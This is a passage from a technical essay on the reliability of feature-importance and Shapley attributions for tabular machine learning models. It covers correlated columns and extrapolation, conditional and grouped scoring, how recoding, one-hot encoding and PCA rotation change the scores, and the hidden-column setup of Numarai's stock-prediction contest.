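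The check would often fail for neural networks. Pairs of small networks had an average correlation of 0.552, not much above the 0.509 between networks and tree ensembles. About a third of the network pairs had correlations below 0.5, compared with a tenth of the tree pairs. Thackshanaramana thinks that networks trained from different random starting points reach different solutions, but did not test this.

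## Shuffling correlated columns: a test with a known answer

When two accurate models rank the columns differently, real data usually can't settle which ranking is right. A simulation can, because the researcher chooses the rule that produces the outcome. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, chose a rule with ten columns:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon.$$

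Each column takes values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. In one version of the data, all ten columns are independent. In the other, columns 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9.

Shuffling replaces a column's value with an independent draw from the same column, and the squared difference between two such draws averages twice the column's variance. The correct permutation importance for a column with coefficient $\beta$ in this rule is therefore $2\beta^2$ times its variance, or $\beta^2/6$ here. The correlation doesn't appear in this formula, so columns 1 to 5 should tie in both versions of the data. The same formula applies to a fitted linear regression, with its estimated coefficients in place of the true ones.

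Hooker and Mentch fitted a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and a linear regression to 2,000 rows. They shuffled each column in turn, ranked the columns by the rise in error, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. When the columns were independent, all three models ranked them correctly. When columns 1 and 2 were correlated, the linear regression still ranked the columns correctly, but the forest and the network ranked those two above columns 3, 4 and 5, which have the same coefficient, and often above column 9, which has a larger one.

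More data only partly solved the problem. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch reduced the coefficients of columns 1 and 2 to 0.8, so that the pair should rank below columns 3 to 5, and varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. Adding rows eliminated the error when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the pair's average rank moved towards the correct value without reaching it.

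### Why the scores go up

The cause is extrapolation. If two columns rise and fall together, the training data contain almost no rows in which one is high and the other low. Shuffling one column creates many such rows, and the model has to make predictions for them.

In a simpler rule from the same paper, $y=x_1+\varepsilon$, column 2 has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with column 1. Suppose both columns equal 0.1 in some row, and shuffling changes column 2 to 0.9. The correct prediction is still 0.1, but a forest has no training rows near (0.1, 0.9). Each of its trees still has a leaf that covers this point, because a tree's leaves divide up the whole space. In one tree, the leaf might hold all training rows with column 1 below 0.2. These rows have low values in both columns, and their average outcome is about 0.1. In another tree, which split on column 2, the leaf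 might hold all training rows with column 2 above 0.8. These rows have high values in both columns, so their average outcome is about 0.9. If half the trees are of each kind, the forest predicts 0.5. The error has risen, so column 2 gets credit for an effect it doesn't have.

Hooker and Mentch fitted 100 forests to data of this kind, using 200 rows for each, and plotted the forests' average output. The output depended almost entirely on column 1 where there were data, but on both columns in the two empty corners.

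This only partly explains the ten-column result, where columns 1 and 2 have equal effects and both scores went up. A split on either column also separates the rows by the combined effect of the two. A rise of 0.1 in column 1 comes with a rise of about 0.2 in the outcome, compared with 0.1 for column 3, so the trees split on the pair more often. A forest tends to flatten effects near the edges of the data, and the extra splits reduce this flattening for the pair.

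Breiman's original version, which measures each tree's error separately, can make the distortion worse. Suppose half the trees use only column 1 and give it the doubled effect, while the other half use only column 2. Shuffling column 1 moves the first group's predictions by twice the correct amount and leaves the second group's unchanged. Averaging the predictions across the forest before measuring the error gives the correct movement, but squaring each tree's movement and then averaging gives twice the correct value. This may be why Hooker and Mentch saw particularly large errors with Breiman's version in small samples.

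Neural networks go wrong in a different way. In the two-column example, the predictions of 100 networks trained on similar data differed more the farther the inputs were from the training rows. Squared error counts deviations in both directions, so this scatter raises the importance score even if the predictions are right on average.

### Which models extrapolate badly

Later tests suggest that the result is more robust for forests than for networks. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-column simulation with 2,000 rows. Their forest's scores also exaggerated the pair's importance, but their network's scores, like the linear regression's, stayed close to those for independent columns. The network explained about 99% of the variation in new data, compared with 85% for the forest.

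Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, found a similar contrast in models that were equally accurate. They generated 10,000 rows with four columns, with a correlation of 0.9 between columns 2 and 3. Column 2 should have scored higher than column 3 because it also interacts with column 1. On a square-root scale, permutation importance was 2.32 for column 2 and 1.58 for column 3 in a neural network, but 1.87 and 2.01 in a random forest, which reversed the order. Both models explained about 97% of the variation on held-out data. Ordinary accuracy tests use realistic rows, so they don't measure how models behave on the unrealistic combinations of values that shuffling creates.

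Zhu and Apley's networks were also erratic when trained on only 200 rows. Zhu and Apley trained 100 networks on data with two nearly identical columns of about equal importance, and in the worst case, marginal Shapley values gave one column 0.69 and the other 0.005. For networks, the problem seems to shrink with more data and careful tuning, at least when the underlying rule is smooth.

Linear regression isn't always safe either. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of columns to a standard dataset of 506 Boston house values. It was the most accurate of their three models, but ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large lots a score of about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to more realistic rows, the score fell to 0.72. Marginal Shapley values had the same problem. For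 one house with a value of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the property tax rate got a score of 448, and the calculation used predictions as low as −1,000.

Anyone who plots the predictions before and after shuffling can see values like these, even without column names. A forest's mistakes are harder to spot. Each leaf holds an average of training outcomes, so even for a strange row, the forest can't predict a value outside their range.

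### Errors about the data and errors about the model

A score can be accurate for the model even when it is wrong about the data. In the two-column example, the forest returns 0.5 at (0.1, 0.9), and its output there depends on column 2. The score is wrong only as an estimate of the score the true rule would get.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) make this distinction explicit in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a revised version of the same paper. They treat importance as an estimate of a quantity that belongs to the underlying relationship, and contrast this with a model audit, which takes a fitted model as given and summarises its behaviour. Zhu and Apley take the auditing view, and blame a model's flaws on the model rather than on the importance measure. They object to shuffling because it gives too much weight to inputs on which nobody will use the model.

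The distinction matters for a larger simulation that Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, published on the Bank's staff blog in June 2026 as *Explainability in machine learning*. They generated two tables, each with 50,000 rows and 50 columns, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of columns plus noise. The columns were independent in one table and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation between two columns was about 0.20 and a smaller number of pairs had stronger correlations. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and explained each one with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one column changes.

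They then compared each method's ranking of the top ten columns with the ranking by true coefficients, and repeated everything 500 times. With independent columns, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated columns, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had a negative correlation. Columns among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten, and columns with little or no effect often took their place.

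Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. Their test doesn't quite show that, because it compares the methods' scores with the coefficients that generated the data. Suppose the outcome depends on column 1, column 2 is a near copy of column 1, and a forest relies on both equally. A method that gives the two columns equal scores describes the forest correctly, but the test counts it as wrong. The drop in agreement therefore includes errors in the models' fit to the data as well as errors in the methods' descriptions of the models.

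The linear regression could help separate them. With 50,000 rows, its coefficients should be close to the true ones unless the noise is heavy or some columns are nearly copies of each other. Permutation importance should then rank columns of similar scale correctly despite the correlation, as it did for Hooker and Mentch. If it ranked them badly even with the linear regression, extrapolation would not be the explanation. A more direct check would also compare each ranking with the fitted model, for instance by making small changes to one column in real rows and recording how much the output changes.

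The source of the error matters little, though, to anyone who uses attributions to learn about the data. The business researchers surveyed by Ragodos and colleagues used them this way, and the simulation is a fair warning for that purpose.

### Shuffling only among similar rows

The most direct remedy is conditional permutation, which keeps a shuffled column consistent with the others. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008. For each tree, their method finds the columns related to the one being shuffled and uses the tree's split points on those columns to divide the rows into bins. It then shuffles values only within each bin, so a row with a high value in column 2 gets its column 1 value from another row where column 2 is high.

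The bins must contain enough rows to shuffle. Zhu and Apley point out that with many related columns the bins have to be wide, so the model may have to extrapolate again. Computing time is another limit. Foote and Krizanc (2025) write in *TRIP* that the method works well for up to about 500 rows but becomes impractical as the data grow.

Borgonovo and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't need trees. It replaces each column's values with their ranks and maps the ranks onto a normal distribution. It then predicts the column from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors between rows, adds them back to the predictions and converts the results to the original scale. The last step uses ranks, so no value can fall outside the column's observed range. The new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the columns are jointly normal once they have been mapped onto normal distributions,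 which is to say that a Gaussian copula describes them.

Some dependent columns don't meet this condition. Suppose columns 1 and 2 are the sine and cosine of a random angle, so every row lies on a circle. For any value of column 2, positive and negative values of column 1 are equally likely, so the best prediction of column 1 is always zero. The prediction errors are then the original values, and shuffling them is the same as ordinary shuffling.

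A third approach uses knockoffs, artificial columns that relate to the other columns just as the originals do but add no information about the outcome. Statisticians developed them to select columns while limiting the share of false selections. Building them requires a model of how all the columns vary together. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, note that this can be as hard as building the model under study, and they cite a proof that no algorithm can efficiently produce useful knockoffs for every distribution.

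Giesecke and colleagues avoid the extra model by replacing a column's value with a reference value, such as the column's average. They then test whether the true value improves the prediction in more than half the rows. This is much faster, but the reference has to be chosen with care because a column's average can be unlikely given the other values in a row.

None of these methods takes column names as input, but the names can affect how an analyst sets up the methods. The normal conversion, for example, assumes that the values have a meaningful order. A column of 1s, 2s and 3s could hold a severity scale or codes for three regions, and the values alone may not show which.

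### Why shared information scores low

Conditional permutation removes unrealistic rows, but it also changes the meaning of the score. The table gives the correct scores for the true rule in the ten-column simulation when columns 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9. The conditional score of 0.033 comes from Borgonovo and colleagues, and the other values follow from the variances.

| Column | Coefficient | Ordinary shuffling | Conditional shuffling |
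|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 3, 4 and 5, each | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 and 2 shuffled together | 1 and 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Under conditional shuffling, column 1 scores lower than column 7, even though column 1's coefficient is twice as large. Once column 2 is known, column 1 can vary only a little, so shuffling it within that range hardly changes the prediction. For two normally distributed columns with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, Zhu and Apley give the conditional score as $2\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$. As the correlation approaches 1, the score approaches zero, no matter how large the coefficient is.

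Drop-and-refit importance has the same property. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that under squared error it measures the same thing as conditional permutation, apart from a factor of two. Let $\mu(X)$ be the best possible prediction from all the columns and $X_{-j}$ all the columns except column $j$. Without column $j$, the best prediction is the average of $\mu$ over the values that column $j$ could take given the others. The error therefore rises by

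$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\mu(X)\mid X_{-j})\bigr].$$

Conditional permutation compares the prediction at the real value of column $j$ with the prediction at another value drawn from the same conditional distribution. The factor of two arises because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance of a single draw.

Both scores are therefore useful for deciding whether to pay for a measurement or keep a column in a model. They are a poor guide to which columns carry the signal, because information shared by two columns adds to neither column's score. Du and colleagues show that this can happen even when the columns are uncorrelated. In their example, column 2 is equally likely to be positive or negative, column 1 is its square, and the outcome depends only on column 1. Column 1 scores zero because it can be computed from column 2, and column 2 scores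 zero because it adds nothing once column 1 is known.

Drop-and-refit also requires the training data, the training method and a new model for every column, so someone who has received only a finished model may be unable to use it. A variant shuffles the column instead of dropping it and trains the new model on the shuffled data, so that both models have the same number of inputs. Hooker and Mentch applied this variant to models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 columns. Breiman's measure ranked temperature as important, but models retrained with temperature shuffled predicted nearly as well as the original. The public dataset also records how warm it felt, which probably supplied the same information.

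Even retraining can mislead. Hooker and colleagues cite work showing that adding a column of pure noise can improve a model's accuracy when the signal is weak. They recommend both drawing realistic replacement values for the column and training a new model on them. This requires another model, and the column still gets no credit for information it shares with other columns.

Du and colleagues propose a different measure for people who do want to credit it. Their method converts the columns into new variables that are independent of each other, scores those variables, and passes the scores back to the original columns according to how strongly each column varies with each variable. Two copies of the same column then both get the full score for the signal they carry. But the scores depend on the conversion, and a high score doesn't mean that the model would perform worse without the column.

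### Moving a column in small steps

Zhu and Apley consider the low conditional scores as serious a problem as extrapolation. Their alternative, accumulated local effects, changes each value only slightly. It divides the range of a column into intervals that hold equal numbers of rows. For each row in an interval, it sets the column to the interval's upper end and then to its lower end, keeping the other columns fixed, and records the difference between the two predictions. It then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages across the range to get a curve for the column's effect. The variance of the curve is the importance score.

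For a linear rule, the score is $\beta^2$ times the column's variance, regardless of the correlation. Ordinary shuffling gives twice that value. Averaging can hide interactions, because a column may raise the prediction in some rows and lower it in others. Zhu and Apley therefore developed a second version that keeps the differences separate, joins them into many curves and measures the variance across all of them.

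In the four-column test, this version gave columns 2 and 3 scores of 1.65 and 1.24 for the random forest. These are in the correct order and close to the network's 1.63 and 1.14. For the networks trained on 200 rows, ordinary shuffling and marginal Shapley values varied two to four times as much between runs, relative to their averages.

Borgonovo and colleagues tried two scores of their own based on the same idea. One ranked the columns of the ten-column simulation incorrectly. The other gave columns 1 and 2 the same importance as columns 3 to 5. Equal importance is correct if the goal is to recover each column's coefficient, but not if it is to measure the unique information in each column.

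The method uses only the model and the input rows, so it works without feature names or outcomes. Models that rely on different near copies still get different scores. The method also helps only when the steps are small, and a column that contains only 0 and 1 allows just one step, across its whole range.

### Testing whether a score is affected

An analyst may not need any of these remedies if the columns are nearly independent. Foote and Krizanc designed a test, TRIP, to show when ordinary permutation scores from a random forest are unreliable. A tree's prediction comes from the training rows in a single leaf, so after shuffling a column, TRIP measures how far each altered row is from the training rows that share its leaves. A large distance means that the forest is basing its prediction on training rows unlike the altered row.

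Shuffling even an independent column produces some distance, so the analyst adds a column of random numbers before training and uses it as a baseline. TRIP compares the distances from shuffling the real column with those from shuffling the random one. To get a p-value, it repeatedly swaps the two labels at random within each row and counts how often the difference is at least as extreme as the one observed.

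In simulations with 500 rows and eight columns, two columns with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of about 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent column was above 0.5. The test also detected the sine and cosine pair, whose relationship would not show up in an ordinary correlation table. In another simulation, where six of the eight columns formed two correlated groups, ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent columns last, while conditional permutation ranked them first.

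Columns with a correlation of 0.25 had p-values mostly between about 0.3 and 0.8, and their scores were slightly too high, so a high p-value doesn't rule out some distortion. Foote and Krizanc also treated conditional permutation as the correct answer when they evaluated the test, so they assumed that shared information should score low.

TRIP doesn't use names, but it uses distances, so a column recorded in large units can dominate the result unless the analyst puts the columns on a common scale. It also works poorly with many columns, because all the distances become similar. For a prostate cancer dataset, Foote and Krizanc kept the 630 most variable of 12,600 genes and combined them into seven new variables before applying the test. They insist that such variables must be interpretable, which is hard to achieve when nobody knows what the original columns mean. TRIP also relies on leaves,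 so it can't be used on a neural network.

### Scoring correlated columns as a group

An analyst can also score correlated columns together, as with the exact copies in models A and B. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting importance for groups of related columns. In the ten-column simulation, columns 1 and 2 score 0.63 together, more than any single column. This isn't apparent from their individual scores, since the two ordinary scores add up to 0.33 and the two conditional ones to 0.07. Hooker and Mentch likewise found that the joint score can't be recovered from the individual ones. They say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle columns in pairs and then retrain.

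Cickovic and Serafino intend the groups to have a clear meaning, such as socioeconomic status or credit behaviour, and admit that defining them can be a research task in itself. If the columns are unlabelled, the analyst has to form the groups from the values. Correlation is the usual starting point, but it misses the number and its square in Du and colleagues' example. Predicting each column from the others would find that pair, because the number determines its square, but it would miss the sine and cosine, because neither helps to predict the average value of the other. TRIP would flag both of those columns without showing that they belong together. The analyst could find such a pair by plotting every two columns against each other, which is feasible for ten columns (45 plots) but not for a thousand (499,500).

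## Recoding, splitting and rotating columns

Every score discussed so far belongs to a column, and analysts routinely choose how to define the columns when they prepare data. They can record age in whole years, in ten-year bands, or as a set of yes/no columns, one for each band. These choices can change attribution scores even when the model stays the same.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this on 2018 US census data from Virginia. Their main dataset has 46,144 people and eight variables. They trained an XGBoost model on it to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explained the predictions with SHAP. For one person, age had the largest score of any column, with a size of 0.99. They then divided the age range into 12 equal intervals and replaced each age with the median age in its interval. The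 size of the age score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although the model and the predicted class stayed the same.

Each interval covered only about six years, so the replacement changed the person's age by a few years at most. Even that can change a tree ensemble's output substantially, because the output jumps at thresholds. If many trees split at age 30, the model's output is very different for ages 29 and 31.

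In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model on the banded ages. The rank of age then changed by as many as 20 places for some people, and it often fell by three to five places where age had ranked first. Banding the ages, retraining the model, or both could have caused these larger changes.

Merging race categories had a similar effect. When Hwang and colleagues trained models with race coded as one category against all the rest, race's average score was lower than with the full set of categories. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, they kept the model fixed and put White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another. The importance of race fell almost to zero, although about 98% of the explanations still pointed to the original prediction. They suspect that the category "White" is a strong signal by itself and that merging dilutes it. They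 also warn that people could use such choices to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

### Which recodings leave the scores alone

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran a similar test with a random forest and a different census dataset. KernelSHAP samples sets of columns, so its scores vary slightly between runs. Patel measured this random variation for 120 people, then replaced each age with the midpoint of a band. With three bands of equal width, the age score typically changed by 0.0215 on a probability scale, 59 times the random variation. With ten bands it changed by 0.0012, still 3.4 times that variation.

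However, the rankings hardly changed. Their median correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.979 for every set of bands, and the top three columns typically stayed the same, so the fall from first to fifth in the Virginia data is probably unusual. The two studies also ranked lists of different lengths. Patel's list had 12 columns, while Hwang and colleagues gave each category its own yes/no column, which made the list long enough for age to move 20 places. That would have been impossible in a list of eight variables.

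Patel also worked out what this kind of test compares. Write $q$ for the step that replaces an age with its band's midpoint, and $\phi(f;x,B)$ for the marginal Shapley values of model $f$ at row $x$ with background data $B$. Then

$$\phi(f\circ q;\,x,B)=\phi(f;\,q(x),q(B)).$$

Since $q$ changes only the age column, applying it before or after the marginal rule mixes the row with background rows gives the same result. Adding a banding step to a fixed model is therefore the same as running the original model on a person of a different age and comparing them with background people whose ages have also changed. The prediction may change too. In Patel's test, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, depending on the bands.

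The same identity shows when a recoding is harmless. Suppose a data owner replaces the values in a column with codes, using a rule $r$ that gives every value its own code, and adds a decoding step to the model. The new model is $g=f\circ r^{-1}$, and

$$\phi(g;\,r(x),r(B))=\phi(g\circ r;\,x,B)=\phi(f;\,x,B).$$

Shapley values and permutation importance stay the same when a column is recoded reversibly and the model decodes it before use. For permutation importance, this is because shuffling the codes and then decoding them gives the same rows as shuffling the original values. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give a similar argument for Shapley values that divide up the variance of a model's output. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove the result for conditional Shapley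 values. An owner can therefore convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, take logarithms of positive numbers or scramble category codes without affecting these scores. Merging values is different because no decoding step can recover the originals.

When a column is recoded, the background data must be recoded too. In the earlier gender example from Chen and colleagues, the score changed because the background row kept its zero, which meant a man under one coding and a woman under the other.

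The result also assumes that nobody retrains the model. A tree algorithm uses only the order of a column's values, so taking logarithms will not change how it divides the training rows, but scrambling the codes can. Scrambling also affects accumulated local effects, even with a fixed model, because that method moves a column in small steps and so depends on which values are neighbours.

### Splitting one column into several

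Storing one quantity in two columns adds a player to the Shapley game. For the model $f=x_1x_2$, with the row (1,1) and a single background row of zeros, the output is 1 only when both columns take their values from the explained row. The column added last therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each column a Shapley value of 1/2.

Now suppose the table stores $x_1$ as two columns, $a$ and $b$, whose product is $x_1$. Both equal 1 in this row. The model is now $a\,b\,x_2$, and all three columns must be known before the output rises to 1. Each comes last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3. Together, $a$ and $b$ score 2/3, and the score of $x_2$ falls to 1/3 even though that column hasn't changed. With $k$ such columns in place of $x_1$, their combined share would be $k/(k+1)$.

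Splitting a quantity can also reduce its share. If $a$ and $b$ are copies of $x_1$ and the model multiplies $x_2$ by the larger of them, either copy is enough. Then $x_2$ gets the credit in every ordering where it doesn't come first, so its share is 2/3 and the two copies together get 1/3.

| How the table stores $x_1$ | Total score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One column | 1/2 | 1/2 |
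| Two columns, both required | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two columns, either one enough | 1/3 | 2/3 |

All three models give the same prediction for this row and for the background row.

The most common split is one-hot encoding, which turns a category such as occupation into a yes/no column for each possible value. Analysts often add the scores of these columns to get a score for the category, as Hwang and colleagues did for race. Amoukou and colleagues show that the sum generally differs from the score the category would get as a single column. In their simulated example, with a three-valued category and three continuous columns, the sum often had the wrong sign, and the scores of the continuous columns also changed.

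Separate yes/no columns also produce impossible rows. If the marginal rule takes some occupation columns from one person and the rest from another, the resulting row can have two occupations or none. Patel avoided both problems by giving the explanation method one column per categorical variable and doing the one-hot encoding inside the model. The forest still received 106 columns, but occupation got one score instead of 15.

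### Rotating the axes

Columns can also be mixtures of other columns. Take $f=x_1+x_2$, where the two inputs are independent and average zero. The marginal Shapley values are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the row (3,1) gets scores of 3 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new columns:

$$u=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad w=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The same function is now $\sqrt2\,u$. Column $u$ gets the whole score of 4, and column $w$ gets zero in every row. Likewise, if both inputs have variance 1 and the outcome equals $f$, the permutation importance scores are 2 and 2 before the rotation and 4 and 0 after it.

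Rotation can also spread credit from one column to two. The function $f=x_1$ uses one original column, but it equals $(u+w)/\sqrt2$, so both new columns get credit. For the row (3,1), $u$ and $w$ get scores of 2 and 1. The number of columns a model relies on therefore depends partly on the choice of axes.

Patel's identity fails here because a rotation changes two columns at once. In the original columns, taking each value from either (1,1) or (1,−1) can only produce those same two rows. But taking $u$ from the first row and $w$ from the second, then converting back, gives (2,0), which can't be a real row if the original columns contain only 1 and −1.

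### Principal components and the credit-card data

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is a standard way to rotate the columns of a table. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the rows, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each new column, called a component, usually draws on all the original ones.

A well-known public dataset on credit-card fraud, *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015), consists almost entirely of such components. It covers 284,807 transactions that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Columns V1 to V28 are principal components. Only the time and amount of each transaction are in their original form, and the other original columns were not released for confidentiality reasons.

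A high importance score for V14 in a fraud model is valid for V14, but it doesn't reveal which of the hidden columns matter, because V14 is a weighted sum of them and the weights are not public. The direction of an effect is also arbitrary, because a principal component multiplied by −1 is still a valid principal component. Flipping the sign leaves the component's importance score unchanged but turns "high values suggest fraud" into "low values suggest fraud".

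Components are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, as the sine and cosine of a random angle do. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) reports that two rank-based correlation measures showed a moderate relationship between V21 and V22 that ordinary correlation did not. Shuffling either column could therefore create unrealistic transactions.

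Some analysts mix the components further by building new columns from their powers and pairwise combinations, as *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) recommends. This may help a simple model detect fraud, but it also divides each component's influence among more columns.

The owner of the hidden columns can get scores for the original inputs, which an outsider can't. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes a credit-risk system in which the predictor sees only a transformed version of each applicant's data. The paper explains that the owner can run the transformation and the predictor together as a single model of the original columns. SHAP then gives scores for recognisable inputs such as credit-limit use and instalment history. The owner doesn't need to reverse the transformation to do this.

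### Choosing the axes on purpose

Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, uses rotation to make a model easier to understand. Let $T$ be a reversible transformation that turns the original columns $x$ into new columns $w=T(x)$. The trained model $f$ then becomes

$$g(w)=f\bigl(T^{-1}(w)\bigr),$$

which takes the new columns, converts them back and runs the original model. An analyst can apply permutation importance or another attribution method to $g$ without any retraining.

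Brenning tried this with a random forest that detects rock glaciers, slow-moving masses of ice and debris, at 1,000 locations in the Chilean Andes. Six of the model's 46 columns described the terrain. The other 40 measured striped textures in satellite images and were often almost copies of each other. Each texture column had low permutation importance, but removing all 40 and retraining the forest lowered its accuracy from 80.1% to 75.9%.

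After Brenning applied PCA to the texture columns, the first two components ranked near the top in importance. Shuffling a component and converting back changes all 40 columns together, so the other texture columns can no longer make up for a shuffled one. Brenning knew what each texture column measured, and so could interpret the first component as roughly the overall strength of the striped pattern and high values of the second as indicating patterns without regular stripes.

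Training the forest on components from the start would have given similar scores but slightly lower accuracy (79.1%). Brenning's approach keeps the more accurate model and changes only the axes used to describe it.

The choice of axes can determine whether a column counts as used. One of Brenning's transformations keeps one column and subtracts from every other column the part that the kept column predicts. Suppose $f=x_1$, both columns have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Keeping column 2 and replacing column 1 with $w=x_1-0.9x_2$ turns the function into $w+0.9x_2$. Column 2 now has a marginal Shapley value of $0.9x_2$, although the original function ignores it, because changing column 2 while holding $w$ fixed also changes column 1.

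Brenning's method needs a reversible transformation. *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach et al., 2025) proposes a version of SHAP that scores human-readable features without a fully reversible transformation, though someone still has to supply those features. Sarpong and Commey point out that a Shapley value is underdetermined if its author does not state the value function. It is also underdetermined if the author does not say how the columns were made.

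### Scoring groups of columns

One remedy for splitting is to treat related columns as a single player, as with the two copies in models A and B. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) divides the whole table into such groups and applies Shapley's formula to them. In the product example, if $a$ and $b$ are grouped, the pair and $x_2$ each get 1/2, the same scores as without the split. Amoukou and colleagues prove that grouping also restores the correct score for a one-hot encoded category.

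Grouping also saves computing time. With 50 columns in five groups, the formula has fewer terms by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

Owen values, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen and not the statistician mentioned above, also divide a group's score among its members. They average only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. In the product example, $a$ and $b$ get 1/4 each and $x_2$ keeps its 1/2. The members' scores always add up to the group's Shapley value.

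Jullum and colleagues prove that the conditional Shapley values of the columns in a group add up to the group's score if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent. With marginal values, the groups don't need to be independent, because the marginal rule averages each function separately. In their simulations with ten columns, the gap between the sum and the group score grew with the correlation between columns, even for a linear model.

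Group scores also solve the rotation problem, as long as columns are mixed only within a group. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group, the group's score is $x_1+x_2$ whether the table contains the original columns or $u$ and $w$. A reversible change within a group is a one-to-one recoding of a single, larger column.

Choosing the groups is harder. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping columns by meaning or by statistical dependence, say that there is "no gold standard", and recommend trying several groupings. In their example, a random forest predicts car insurance claims from 23 columns, which they sort into personal information, track record and details of the car. The track record of a 37-year-old man with ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence greatly increased his predicted probability of a claim. This explanation is useful, but the groups came from the column names. The personal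 group includes gender, the value of the home and the distance to work, and no obvious pattern in the values would put these three together.

An analyst without feature names can still recover some groups of columns. One-hot columns are easy to recognise because exactly one of them equals 1 in every row, and correlation can reveal near copies. Other splits can't be detected from the data. For example, if a two-digit number is stored as a tens digit and a units digit, the two columns can be independent. The owner could solve this by publishing which columns belong together without saying what they mean.

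Even that wouldn't help with the credit-card data, because PCA mixed the hidden columns together before anyone could group them. A group containing only some of V1 to V28 may not correspond to any group of the original columns. But the analyst can put all 28 in one group, whose marginal Shapley value is exactly what the hidden columns would get as a group. That value shows how much of a prediction comes from the hidden information as a whole, compared with the time and the amount of the transaction.

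## Numerai: stock prediction on columns with hidden meanings

Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund, runs a contest on obscured data that it updates continually, unlike the credit-card data, which are one fixed table. Entrants predict which stocks will do better than others and can back a prediction with a stake in NMR, a cryptocurrency. Good predictions earn more NMR, and Numerai destroys part of the stake behind bad ones, so entrants lose money when their models stop working. The fund averages the submissions, weighted by stake, into a "Meta Model" that it uses in its trading. The fund managed more than $900 million by December 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*.

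Entrants usually start with gradient-boosted trees. Numerai's *Models* lists the settings of the fund's earlier benchmark models, the smaller of which had 20,000 trees with up to 64 leaves each. A model with up to 1.28 million leaves is too large to read directly, so entrants depend on summary scores to find out what it is doing.

### What entrants can see

Each row describes one stock at one point in time, called an era. The outcome is the stock's later return, minus the part explained by the market, country, sector and other common factors. If Apple rises 10% while US technology stocks rise 8%, the remainder is 2%. Stocks in the same era share news and market conditions, so Numerai's *Data* advises entrants to treat each era as one observation. Entrants typically calculate the correlation between predictions and outcomes within each era, then average these correlations across eras.

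Most columns contain only the whole numbers 0 to 4, which represent bins. An entrant can see that a stock is in a column's top bin, but not the value that put it there. If a column has no data for an era, Numerai fills it with 2, the middle bin.

Numerai also publishes a metadata file, which in Numerai's *v5.2 Dataset* (2025) holds statistics about each column and some ready-made sets of columns. Earlier versions also sorted the columns into named groups. *Deep incremental learning models for financial temporal tabular datasets with distribution shifts* (2023) lists ten of them, including Intelligence, Charisma and Rain. The names don't reveal what the columns measure, but an entrant can still score each group as a single player. The groups weren't fully separate, though, because Numerai built the Rain columns from columns in other groups.

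The fund obscures the data so that it can give them away without entrants using their models elsewhere. According to *Office Hours with Arbitrage*, Numerai's collection of questions and answers, the fund tried homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted values, but one megabyte of data grew to 16 gigabytes. The collection gives a second reason for secrecy. Entrants had used fast, detailed feedback on their scores to work out what some columns were, and Numerai worried that revealing categories such as country would encourage bad models.

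### What version 6.0 still hides

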